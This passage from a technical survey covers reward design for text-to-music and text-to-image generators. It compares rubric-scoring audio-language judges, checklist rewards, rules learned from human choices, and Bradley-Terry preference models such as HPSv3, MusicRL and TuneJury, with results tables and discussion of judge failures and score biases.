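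Each dimension has a definition and a list of things to listen for, because its name alone leaves too much open to interpretation. For rhythm, the list includes how clear the pulse is, whether the timing drifts, where the accents fall and whether the parts stay together. A second list covers what the judge should ignore. A clip doesn't get a higher rhythm score for being fast, loud or dense, or a lower one for leaving out a beat on purpose. The second list matters more in training than in ordinary evaluation, because if the judge scores louder clips higher, the generator can easily raise its score by making its clips louder.

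The scale has anchors at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. For rhythm, 0 means broken timing with no usable pulse, 5 means mostly steady but mechanical timing, and 8 means a strong groove that suits the genre. A judge might always pick the nearest anchor, which would give many clips for the same prompt the same score. The judge is therefore told to rate five smaller checks from 0 to 2 and add up the results. A steady beat alone can earn at most 2 of the 10 points for rhythm, and one serious glitch limits the production score to 3.

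Wang and colleagues set the weights by hand before any training run. Here is the calculation for one clip:

| Dimension | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Style and instrumentation | 0.15 | 7 | 1.05 |
| Melody | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Rhythm | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Structure | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Production | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 |
| Musicality | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 |
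| **Reward** | 1.00 | | **6.70** |

The clip scores fairly well despite its poor structure because a weighted mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Raising the structure mark from 4 to 8 would add 0.60 to the score. Raising both the prompt alignment mark from 8 to 10 and the production mark from 9 to 9.67 would add the same amount in total.

A dimension's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its marks differ among clips for the same prompt. Suppose the marks for prompt alignment span 0.4 of a point and those for production span 3 points. Prompt alignment can then change the reward by at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and production by at most 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, although prompt alignment has the larger weight. These spreads are worth computing on a few hundred clips before trusting any set of weights.

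### Screening the judge

Before training for a particular tempo, key or set of instruments, Wang and colleagues ran each judge on 150 clips with known attributes from the untrained generator. They checked that the judge returned valid scores, didn't give every dimension the same score, and scored clips with the requested attribute higher than clips without it. For instruments, they also replaced the ones named in the prompt with others, which should lower the score. If the score doesn't fall, the judge is probably rewarding pleasant music regardless of the prompt.

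When an answer was malformed, their software asked once more, and if the second answer was also malformed, it skipped that rating. It never recorded a zero instead, which would have trained the generator to avoid a clip that might have been good.

Two other methods can help check whether a model can apply a rubric. In *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, Nam (2026) asked Qwen3-Omni the same questions with the right audio, with empty audio and with audio from another item. If an answer stays correct without the right audio, the model probably inferred it from the wording of the question. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following via Fine-Grained Feedback from Audio-Aware Large Language Models* (2026) describes test clips made by joining two to four recordings of single sounds, so the correct order of events is known from the start.

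These checks are easy for attributes with a right answer. Groove and musicality don't have one, so checking whether a judge separates good clips from bad ones on them requires human ratings. Wang and colleagues describe their 150-clip screen only for the three measurable attributes. For the seven-dimension rubric, they evaluated each judge by training on its scores.

### Training on the music rubric

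The group tested every trained generator on 553 captions that were not in its training data and scored the clips with three automatic measures, none of which was part of the rubric reward. The measures were CLAP, SongEval (which predicts musicians' ratings of songs) and Audiobox-Aesthetics (which predicts ratings of audio quality).

In the first experiment, the group trained MusicGen-small with DPO, ranking the clips for each prompt either by one of the three measures or by a judge's rubric score. The approximate changes from the untrained generator were:

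| Clips ranked by | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +6% | +2% | −3% |
| SongEval | +2% | +9% | −5% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | −8% | −2% | +9% |
| Rubric, Music Flamingo | +2.4% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Rubric, Qwen2-Audio | +2.2% | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Rubric, Qwen3-Omni | +0.6% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

Training on any single measure lowered at least one of the others, while each of the three rubric runs raised all three measures. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a rubric is a broader and more stable reward. That is plausible, and the same pattern across three different judges supports it. But the rubric runs changed the generator's scores far less, and a generator that has hardly changed is less likely to have become worse on any measure. A fairer test would compare the rewards after each had changed the generator by the same amount.

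DPO changed no measure on ACE-Step by more than about 2.5%, and ranking clips by CLAP slightly lowered the CLAP score. Of the three judges, only Qwen3-Omni produced a gain on all three measures, and the largest gain was about 1.5%. Qwen2-Audio's run had very little training data because the group kept only pairs of clips whose scores differed by at least 4 points, which left 30 pairs from 4,416 prompts.

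The group ran DiffusionNFT with each judge in two ways. In joint scoring, the judge gives all seven marks in one answer. In separate scoring, it gives each mark in a new conversation, so that one mark can't influence the next, at the price of seven calls per clip. The approximate changes were:

| Judge | Scoring | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo | Joint | −18% | −11% | −15% |
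| Music Flamingo | Separate | +6% | +3% | +3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Joint | −26% | +61% | +14% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Separate | −34% | +31% | +8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Joint | +4% | +1% | +7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Separate | +8% | +5% | +5% |

Qwen3-Omni was the only judge that worked with both kinds of scoring. Training with its separate scores produced the generator that listeners preferred to the untrained one in a small test. The group reports one DiffusionNFT run per setting, all with the same random seed, so a difference of a few percentage points between two rows may not mean much.

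Some of DiffusionNFT's advantage over DPO may come from a better rubric. The group collected the DPO ratings earlier, with a shorter rubric that had the same dimensions and weights but only a one-sentence definition and rough score bands for each dimension. The group added the evidence lists and detailed anchors later, and only the DiffusionNFT runs used them. Nobody tested the two versions with the same training method, so it isn't known how much the careful wording contributes.

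### How two of the judges failed

When Music Flamingo scored all seven dimensions jointly, it gave them the same value on more than 98% of clips, even though the instructions explicitly told it not to copy one mark into the other fields. A clip that gets 7 on every dimension has a reward of 7 whatever the weights are, so the rubric is reduced to a single overall impression. After the generator was trained with this reward, all three outside measures fell, but the same judge scored its clips higher on all seven dimensions, so the run would have looked successful from the reward alone.

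Checking for identical marks takes minutes, needs no human labels, and would have exposed this failure before training. Separate scoring fixed it, but the improvement didn't last. In a longer run with separate scoring, the outside measures were better after 50 and 100 updates than after 150 and 200, while the judge's own score kept rising.

Qwen2-Audio's failure is harder to catch because two of the three measures improved greatly. SongEval rose by 61% with joint scoring, more than in any other run. But CLAP, the only one of the three that uses the caption, fell by a quarter to a third. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded general musical polish at the expense of matching the prompt.

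Prompt alignment already had the largest weight in the rubric, so changing the weights may not be enough to prevent this. If Qwen2-Audio gave similar alignment marks to most clips for a prompt, that dimension would have had little influence on training. Or the marks may have varied but followed polish too. Swapping in the wrong prompt and seeing whether the score falls would help distinguish these two cases, but Wang and colleagues used that kind of check only for instruments. Separate scoring didn't help, and caption match fell further with it.

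### When software can measure the quality

Software can measure tempo, key and instrumentation directly, so the group could compare a rubric with those measurements. For each attribute, they trained ACE-Step twice with the same settings, once with Qwen3-Omni's joint rubric scores as the reward and once with the software's output. The task rubrics gave 60% of the weight to the requested attribute and the rest to related qualities such as a steady beat.

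For tempo, the software estimates the number of beats per minute, $\hat b$, and compares it with the requested number, $b^*$:

$$r=\exp\!\big(-0.058\,\max(0,\ |\hat b-b^*|-5)\big).$$

The reward for tempo is 1 if a clip is within 5 beats per minute of the request, about 0.56 if it is 15 off, and about 0.04 if it is at 60 when the request was 120. The reward for key is 1 if the software detects exactly the requested key and 0 otherwise. The reward for instruments compares how strongly the software detects the requested instruments with how strongly it detects the most prominent other instrument on a list of five.

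The same software also measured the results:

| Attribute | Untrained | Best with direct measurement | Best with rubric | Share of the gain recovered by the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo score | 0.27–0.28 | 0.555 | 0.353 | About a quarter |
| Correct key | 4.3–4.5% | 12.6% | 4.8% | None |
| Instrument score | 0.414 | 0.592 | 0.443 | About a sixth |

Guessing among 24 possible keys would be right 4.2% of the time, so the rubric-trained generator never learned to follow the requested key. This was predictable from the screening, where Qwen3-Omni's marks didn't separate clips in the right key from clips in the wrong one. According to the paper, the group did not train configurations that failed a check, but it evidently made an exception here. The result is a good reason to take the screening seriously. Training on the rubric improved the instrument score only briefly, and by update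 30 the score had fallen below its starting point. In all three cases, the rubric score itself kept rising.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rubric, because the direct reward and the final test were the same measurement. The tempo rubric also gave partial credit to a clip whose beat could reasonably be counted at half or double speed, while the software penalises such clips heavily. The tempo score was still rising when the rubric run ended. These points could explain part of the gap on tempo, but not the complete failure on key.

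Here the rubric failed on key, which has an exact definition, while the same judge and training method brought modest gains on broad measures of musical quality. An exact definition helps a judge only if the judge can detect the property in the audio, and current audio-language models are poor at recognising pitch. A program can apply the definition directly, so it is usually the better choice for key or tempo. A rubric is most useful for qualities that people can describe but software can't measure.

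The evidence for this second part is weaker. Groove has no direct measurement, so nobody can work out what share of the possible improvement the rubric recovered. The support comes from a rise of a few per cent in the scores given by predictors of human ratings. The study does establish that difficulty in defining a quality doesn't by itself rule out a rubric.

### A new checklist for each prompt

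Wang and colleagues used one general rubric for every prompt, whereas *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write a separate checklist for each image prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini generates up to ten criteria in each of several rounds, then selects the ten most important from the combined list. For a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater, the items might require exactly one white cat, navy and white stripes on the sweater, a setting that suits a soccer game, and realistic light and shadow. The same model then scores each generated image 1 or 0 on each item, and the reward is the share of items that the image passes.

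A checklist of ten yes-or-no questions separates images better than a single pass-or-fail test because it allows eleven possible rewards instead of two. Two images with the right number of animals can still score differently on the stripes or the lighting. In tests with Phi3, a 3.8-billion-parameter generator that produces images token by token, checklists of four items gave a GenEval score of 0.787, ten gave 0.847 and twelve gave 0.843. Yes-or-no answers also worked better than marks on a continuous scale, which gave 0.817.

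Phi3's GenEval score before this training was 0.762, and the best of six other rewards raised it to 0.809. The checklists also raised the scores of two diffusion models, Qwen-Image from 0.841 to 0.909 and FLUX.1-dev from 0.812 to 0.897, while HPSv2, a preference model, lowered both models' scores. The GenEval gains are less surprising than they look, because the instructions for choosing checklist items listed GenEval's priorities, such as counting, colour and position, and reserved six or seven of the ten places for them.

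Aesthetic scores rose too, which wasn't guaranteed, because a reward for getting the details right could have led to duller pictures. Feng and colleagues scored the images with a separate aesthetic predictor that they hadn't used in training. Phi3's average rose from 4.96 to 5.36, the highest of any reward they tried (HPSv2 reached 5.29). Qwen-Image's rose from 5.33 to 5.68, second to HPSv2 at 5.78.

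They suggest that detailed feedback gives the generator more to learn from. A more direct explanation is that the checklist also rewarded visual quality, since three or four of its ten items covered general qualities such as realism and a coherent scene. Either way, written criteria improved a quality that is hard to put into words nearly as much as a model trained on human preferences did, or slightly more. However, the aesthetic predictor's score is itself learned and may favor a narrow kind of beauty.

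Results also depend on the judge's ability. Feng and colleagues had ten people check 1,000 checklist items, and o4-mini's verdicts agreed with theirs in 94.8% of cases. When smaller open models replaced o4-mini during Phi3's training, the GenEval score dropped to 0.812 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 0.791 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Even o4-mini miscounts overlapping objects, which happens most in poor images. On the weakest generator they trained, counting didn't improve (0.250 before and 0.247 after), although the overall score rose from 0.524 to 0.601. A judge that is reliable on good images may therefore fail on images from a weak generator, where improvement is most needed.

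The method is also expensive. Each prompt needs 16 images and ten verdicts per image, for a total of 160 judge calls. One pass through the 11,000 training prompts cost about $1,180.

Splitting a request into yes-or-no items helps with audio too. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) built the *AnyAudio-Judge* benchmark of 7,920 samples of speech, sound effects, music and film audio, half of them paired with a description that doesn't fit. Some of the wrong descriptions change only one detail, such as the order of two sounds. On the English version, Qwen3-Omni was right 61% of the time when it judged the whole description at once. Its accuracy rose to 77% when it judged each item separately and its score was the average probability it gave to "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better with the split (77.3%) than without it (77.7%), so the method seems to help mainly weaker judges.

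Li, Tan and colleagues then trained their own judge on 105,000 examples, and it reached 84%. They also used it as a reward to make a speech generator follow instructions more closely. The judge's questions are about whether the audio fits its description, so a high score isn't evidence that a piece of music is good.

### Learning the rules from people's choices

In all these methods, a person or a model decides what belongs in the rubric, so the rubric may not match what people prefer. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its rules from people's choices. The method requires 256 pairs of images, each with its prompt and a record of which image someone preferred. The pairs come from one of two large collections, HPDv3 or Pick-a-Pic, and cover a wide range of prompts.

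Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains why the preferred image might be better and turns the explanation into general rules. This produces a long list with many weak and overlapping entries. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then applies every rule to every image, and its score for a rule is the probability it gives to "yes". For pair $i$ and rule $j$, let $\Delta s_j^{(i)}$ be the first image's score minus the second's, and let $z^{(i)}$ be 1 if the person preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The weights come from a sparse logistic regression:

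$$\min_w\ \lambda\sum_j |w_j|-\sum_i \log\sigma\!\Big(z^{(i)}\sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_j^{(i)}\Big).$$

The second sum favours weights that predict people's choices. For example, two rules might have weights of 1.5 and 0.8. If the first image scores 0.4 higher on the first rule and 0.1 lower on the second, the weighted difference is 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, and the predicted chance that a person prefers it is $\sigma(0.52)$, or about 63%. The first sum penalises every weight, so a rule that adds little to the prediction ends up with a weight of zero. This removes most duplicate rules.

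Kao and colleagues keep the rules with the largest positive weights, up to 20. They discard those with negative weights because a rule that lowers the reward when an image satisfies it is hard to interpret, and discarding them also improved accuracy slightly. They then pick 16 pairs that the current rules get wrong and have Gemini work out what is missing and write new rules. They repeat this for ten rounds and keep the version that does best on separate pairs. The process takes two to four hours on four graphics cards. In later rounds, more of the 16 pairs contain two images that already score highly, which pushes the new rules towards finer distinctions.

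The method's main attraction is that it uses only 256 pairs, though that number somewhat understates how much preference data is involved. Kao and colleagues choose the pairs using an existing reward model, which estimates how clear each preference is.

They tested the rules on the two source collections and on 1,000 expert choices from a newer benchmark, MMRB2. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which each method picked the image that people preferred, using the rules learned from HPDv3:

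| Method | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B comparing two images directly | 60.4 | 62.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with learned rules | 63.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash comparing two images directly | 65.6 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with learned rules | 70.0 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| HPSv2, a preference model | 65.6 | 70.5 | 54.6 |
| HPSv3, a preference model | 74.0 | 67.3 | 59.4 |

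On MMRB2, the rules improve the small judge's result by 3 points but don't improve Gemini's. Their larger benefit is letting a judge score one image at a time, as most training methods require. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored single images without any rules, it gave both images the same score in about 63% of MMRB2 pairs. Adding up 20 probabilities nearly eliminates these ties.

Kao and colleagues also used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. On TIIF, a benchmark of how well images follow instructions, the score for short prompts rose from 65.3 to 71.6, compared with 68.8 with HPSv3 as the reward. On short prompts from UniGenBench++, a similar benchmark, the rules raised the score from 61.0 to 62.7, while HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8. In one example, the prompt described only a chef's hat behind a snowball, but the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person and still got a high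 reward.

Much of this advantage seems to come from having explicit rules at all. AutoRule, an older method that gives every rule the same weight, reached 69.1 and 62.1 on the same two benchmarks. Both measure whether an image follows its prompt, which suits written rules. There is also some evidence of broader appeal. When 30 people compared the outputs of four generators for 20 prompts, they chose the one trained on the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

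The rules were partly a response to a weakness in ordinary prompted judges, which Kao and colleagues say can be up to 10% less accurate than learned preference models. Their results vary by benchmark. On HPDv3, the judges that compared images directly trailed HPSv3 by 8 to 14 percentage points. On Pick-a-Pic, Gemini was within 0.2 points of the best preference model, and on MMRB2 it beat HPSv3 by 11 points. HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3's training data, so its lead there is partly due to being fitted to those annotators' tastes and that kind of image. A preference model is therefore most likely to beat a prompted judge when a team has many ratings of outputs like the ones it wants to improve.

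## Training a score on human ratings

A preference model supplies a reward without anyone writing down what makes an output good. It is trained on ratings from people who choose the better of two images or clips, or score each one, and its prediction for a new output is the reward. Developers still influence what counts as good when they choose who judges, what the judges compare, and whether the judges see the prompt.

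### From choices to a score

Most preference models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a score $r(x,c)$, and the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring output. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, training minimises

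$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\big)\big],$$

where $x^+$ is the output the person chose. If the chosen output already scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. DPO has the same loss, except that it takes the scores from the generator's own log-ratios instead of a separate network.

The gap reflects how consistently people choose the same clip. If 73 people in 100 choose it, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, whether they found the difference slight or enormous. A faint hiss that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a melody that two thirds of listeners love and the rest dislike. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. That does no harm in fine-tuning, which compares outputs for the same prompt.

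A team that collects marks instead of choices usually trains the network to predict the average mark. Either way, the network normally starts from an existing encoder and adds a small part that turns the encoder's embedding into a number. In the music model that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *TuneJury*, for example, the added part has 2.8 million parameters and trains in minutes on one graphics card.

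### Image scores from LAION to HPSv3

LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, released an aesthetic predictor in 2022. It is a small network on top of CLIP embeddings that predicts how people would rate an image's looks. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt still gets a high score. The main models of 2023 do take the prompt as input, and they learned from people's choices between images: ImageReward from 137,000 comparisons, PickScore from more than 500,000 choices by users of an image-generation site, and HPSv2 from 798,000 choices by annotators.

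Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued in *HPSv3* that these collections were out of date and too narrow, since they contained few images from recent generators and no high-quality photographs. Their collection, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons. For most of it, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, after qualifying by agreeing with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The rest came from users of the image generator Midjourney, who had picked a favourite among their own images. Average agreement between annotators was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPSv2's data.

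The group trained only on annotated pairs with over 95% confidence in the result. This gives cleaner labels but discards the pairs on which people disagreed. A model trained this way probably learns more about what nearly everyone rejects than about matters of taste.

The photographs were meant to give the model examples of higher quality than anything generators produce. However, the group selected them with LAION's aesthetic predictor, keeping the top 10% in each category, so the older model's scores helped to define the top of the new scale.

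The group tested how often each model picked the image that people preferred:

| Model | ImageReward's test pairs | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

All the older models do much worse on the newer images, and new data alone didn't fix this. A CLIP-based model trained in the same way as HPSv3 reached only 63.5% on HPDv3. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters reached 76.3% with an ordinary pairwise loss, but a 2-billion-parameter version reached only 66.3%, so most of the gain depended on the larger network.

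HPSv3 also introduces a loss that accounts for uncertainty in the scores. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, and a larger standard deviation pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. If two means are 2 apart, the predicted preference for the higher-scoring image is 88% with no uncertainty and about 82% when each score has a standard deviation of 1. This loss added 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on PickScore's test pairs.

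Preference models also acquire biases from their training data. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, used nine reward models to choose training pairs for generators that fill in missing parts of images. HPSv2 was biased towards bright, intricate and vividly coloured images, while PickScore was biased the other way, a difference the group traced to the models' training data. But when Ma, Shui and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds, the results were oversaturated, so the direction of a bias may depend on the generator and on how a team applies the score. Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of their preference model's training images to make the model less sensitive to these properties.

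The distinction between a preference model and a judge is less clear in newer systems. UnifiedReward is a single model that assesses both image generation and image understanding. *RubricRM* (2026) uses rubrics that vary by case, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) turns implicit preferences into explicit criteria, as AutoRubric-T2I does.

### MusicRL: 300,000 choices from users

Music has much less data. The largest collection is still the one used in *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024). Google let the public use its generator MusicLM on a website, where each prompt produced two 20-second clips and the user could award a trophy to one. The site didn't tell users what to listen for. The researchers kept only choices by users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs. The survey *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) describes the collection as private,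 so other teams can't build on it.

The group used three separate rewards:

- Prompt match was the similarity between the prompt and the clip according to MuLan, a counterpart of CLAP for music.
- Audio quality came from a network that predicts listeners' marks from 1 to 5. Three people had rated each training clip, with instructions to ignore musicality and judge only the sound.
- User preference came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on the 300,000 pairs. It started from MusicLM's own weights, because a version trained from scratch did no better than chance.

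The preference model predicted 60% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. Disagreement among users limits how accurately any model can predict single votes. If 60% of users would choose one clip and 40% the other, even a model that always picks the majority's choice is right only 60% of the time. Members of the team also judged 156 of the pairs and agreed with the users in 60% of them. An earlier study of text summaries found agreement of 73% to 77%.

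A score this noisy can still improve a generator, because its random errors, though not any consistent bias, tend to cancel over the thousands of comparisons used in training.

The group fine-tuned MusicLM with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, then had experienced listeners rate clips for 101 prompts:

| Generator | Reward | Wins against MusicLM, without ties | Mean mark out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
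| MusicLM | None | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Prompt match and audio quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | User preference | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R's rewards, then user preference | 87% | 3.82 |

Two fairly simple rewards did at least as well as the preference model trained on 300,000 votes. However, the test favoured the simple rewards, because raters were told to consider prompt match and audio quality along with overall appeal, while the users who voted had no instructions. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge this difference between voters and raters. The votes did add something the simpler rewards missed, since MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of comparisons that had a winner.

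The prompt had little influence on which clip users preferred. They chose the clip with the better MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs, and removing the prompt from the preference model's input hardly changed its accuracy. Audio quality alone predicted 53.3% of preferences. When the model was given only 3 to 5 seconds of each clip, enough to judge the sound but not how the music develops, its accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. The group concludes that users cared about musical qualities beyond prompt match and audio quality, which is plausible, although the group reached this conclusion by elimination.

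A preference model's score may not depend on the prompt, even when the prompt is one of its inputs. Training MusicLM on user preference raised its predicted audio quality from 3.5 to 4.0 but slightly lowered its MuLan score, which measures how well the music matches the prompt, from 0.58 to 0.55. Pushing the same reward too far lowered the MuLan score drastically.

### Open scores for music and audio

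Two widely used open scoring models are trained on human ratings, and neither takes the prompt as input. Professional musicians rated the 2,399 songs in SongEval's dataset for coherence, memorability, naturalness, clarity and overall musicality, and its model predicts those five ratings. Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics predicts listeners' ratings of speech, music and other sounds on four scales: production quality, production complexity, enjoyment of the content, and how useful the content would be.

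For *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 generators. For each pair, annotators chose one clip for musicality and one for how well it followed its instructions, which could include lyrics or a reference recording. Human comparisons are expensive, so they also had Qwen3-Omni compare about 130,000 pairs in both orders, and kept the 110,000 for which its choices didn't depend on the order. They trained their preference model, CMI-RM, first on Qwen3-Omni's choices and then on human ones.

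TuneJury, from June 2026, uses only human judgements. Kim and colleagues pooled about 22,000 pairs from four open collections and trained on 17,554 of them. Most came from AIME, a set of crowdworkers' choices. The rest came from MusicPrefs, another such set; Music Arena, a website where users vote between two generated clips; and SongEval, whose ratings the group converted into pairs.

Both groups tested their models on the same two sets of choices:

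| Model | Music Arena votes | Ma, Xia and colleagues' musicality choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni as judge | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Audiobox production quality | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Audiobox production complexity | 58.7% | 59.0% |
| SongEval | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% |

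The trained models generally beat the prompted judges, despite being much smaller. CMI-RM's 78.2% slightly overstates its performance, because it trained on other choices by the same annotators. When three people judged the 500 test pairs again, they agreed with the original musicality choices 75.2% of the time. CMI-RM's slightly higher figure doesn't mean it judges musicality better than they do, since it may have learned the original annotators' habits, and with 500 pairs a difference of three points could be chance.

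Using every available score as a reward is risky. Audiobox's complexity score, for example, may well measure complexity accurately, but people prefer the more complex clips only slightly more often.

Kim and colleagues argue for choices over ratings because, they say, people use a 1-to-5 scale differently and each person's use of it drifts between sessions. Choosing between two clips needs no shared scale. The argument is reasonable, but SongEval, which was trained on ratings, does slightly better than TuneJury in both columns. The models also differ in other ways, and the encoder may matter more than the kind of judgement. Replacing TuneJury's encoders with one designed for music and text, while keeping the training data the same, raised its accuracy on Ma, Xia and colleagues' choices from 73.8% to 76.8%.

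TuneJury's accuracy on its own test pairs is 70.9% overall, but it varies widely by dataset, with 67.4% on AIME and 90.8% on SongEval. The SongEval figure is higher because its pairs include only songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point, which removes the hard cases. TuneJury is right 97% of the time when its scores for two clips differ by more than about 2.6, but it does no better than guessing when they differ by less than 0.13. Clips that one generator makes from the same prompt will often have scores that close.

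TuneJury is also limited by its training material, nearly all of which is generated. In a separate test, it ranked real recordings below clips from two versions of MusicGen, although listeners had rated the real recordings highest. Its accuracy also drops over time. It was only about 54% on Music Arena votes cast in February and March 2026, after its training data ended, though Kim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to noisier votes. With 100 new pairs, they can recover about 5 percentage points by adding a correction for each new generator. This helps when comparing generators but not when fine-tuning one, because the correction adds the same amount to the score of every clip from that generator and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

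### What happened when TuneJury guided training

Kim and colleagues tested the score as a training signal with expert iteration, a simple alternative to the algorithms in the first section. They had a small flow-matching generator make nine clips for each of 100 prompts, then continued ordinary training on only the 90 highest-scoring clips. With the highest of three learning rates, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gain predicts that people would prefer the new clip about 60% of the time.

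Even this modest gain is uncertain, because the group tested the generator on the same 100 prompts that its training clips came from. The clips matched their prompts slightly better, as measured by CLAP, but became less similar to a reference set of 706 real recordings. Repeating the procedure at the slowest rate eventually brought the score below its starting point.

A reward for loudness or for high frequencies could also produce a rising score and growing distance from real music. The conflict between the two therefore doesn't show that TuneJury captures a real preference, although the group regards it as evidence for this.

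The same team reports a better result in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry. This time the team selected clips using a combination of TuneJury and CLAP scores, and for most of the fine-tuning it mixed the 64 selected clips with about 535,000 clips of human-made music. The average TuneJury score rose from 0.03 to 0.52, the CLAP score from 0.262 to 0.290, and the distance from real recordings fell slightly. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the improvement, but keeping plenty of real music in the training set is an obvious candidate.

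The competition entry also showed that TuneJury tended to give higher scores to recordings with singing. Before expert iteration, the team had labelled every training clip with its TuneJury score so that the generator could learn what high-scoring music sounds like and produce it on request. The generator therefore learned to add voice-like artefacts, even though the competition was for instrumental music. When the team removed the vocals before scoring the training clips, the Fréchet distance from instrumental recordings was 0.337 instead of 0.515.

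Ma, Xia and colleagues used CMI-RM more cautiously. They generated up to ten clips for each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, without changing the generator. Listeners generally preferred the selected clips, although for one of the two generators, choosing from ten was little better than choosing from three. Listeners still preferred real recordings to any of these clips.

### When one score stands for everyone

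A single score doesn't show why listeners preferred one clip to another. If they preferred it for its clean sound, training on that score may improve only the sound, even if the team wanted better melodies. Separate scores make this problem easier to spot. CMI-RM gives one score for musicality and one for following instructions, and SongEval gives five scores.

However, separate scores aren't necessarily independent. In 82% of their votes, Ma, Xia and colleagues' annotators preferred the same clip on both counts, so the data contain relatively few examples of a good clip that ignores its instructions. CMI-RM's two scores have a rank correlation of 0.85. They are therefore least informative when a clip does well on one count and badly on the other, which is what a team would most like to detect.

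Differences in taste raise a harder problem, because fine-tuning can turn a modest majority preference into almost the only style a model produces. In Brielmann and Pelli's study, photograph ratings depended more on personal than shared taste, and Cideron and colleagues point out that "upbeat workout music" could mean a retro guitar solo to one person and techno-pop to another. Suppose 60% of listeners prefer dense arrangements and 40% prefer sparse ones. A Bradley-Terry model gives dense arrangements a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, which correctly describes the split, but fine-tuning raises the score instead of reproducing the split. If the base model makes both kinds equally often and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model makes dense arrangements $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or nearly 60, times as often as sparse ones.

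A related bias appears in CMI-RM, which tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher musicality scores than electronic or experimental music. This matters little when the prompt fixes the genre, but otherwise changing genre may be the easiest way for a generator to raise its score.

One reply is to learn a score for each person. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, describe each image with 50 scores that are the same for everyone, which they derived from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. Only the weights are personal:

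$$r_u(x,c)=\lambda_u^{\top}s(x,c),\qquad \lambda_u=G+b_u,$$

where $s$ contains the 50 scores, $G$ the weights that users share and $b_u$ the deviations of user $u$. A penalty keeps the deviations small unless the user's choices support them. If one image scores 0.5 higher on the first dimension and 0.3 lower on the second, a user with weights of 2 and 1 has a gap of 0.7 and a 67% chance of preferring it. A user with weights of −1 and 2 has a gap of −1.1 and a 25% chance.

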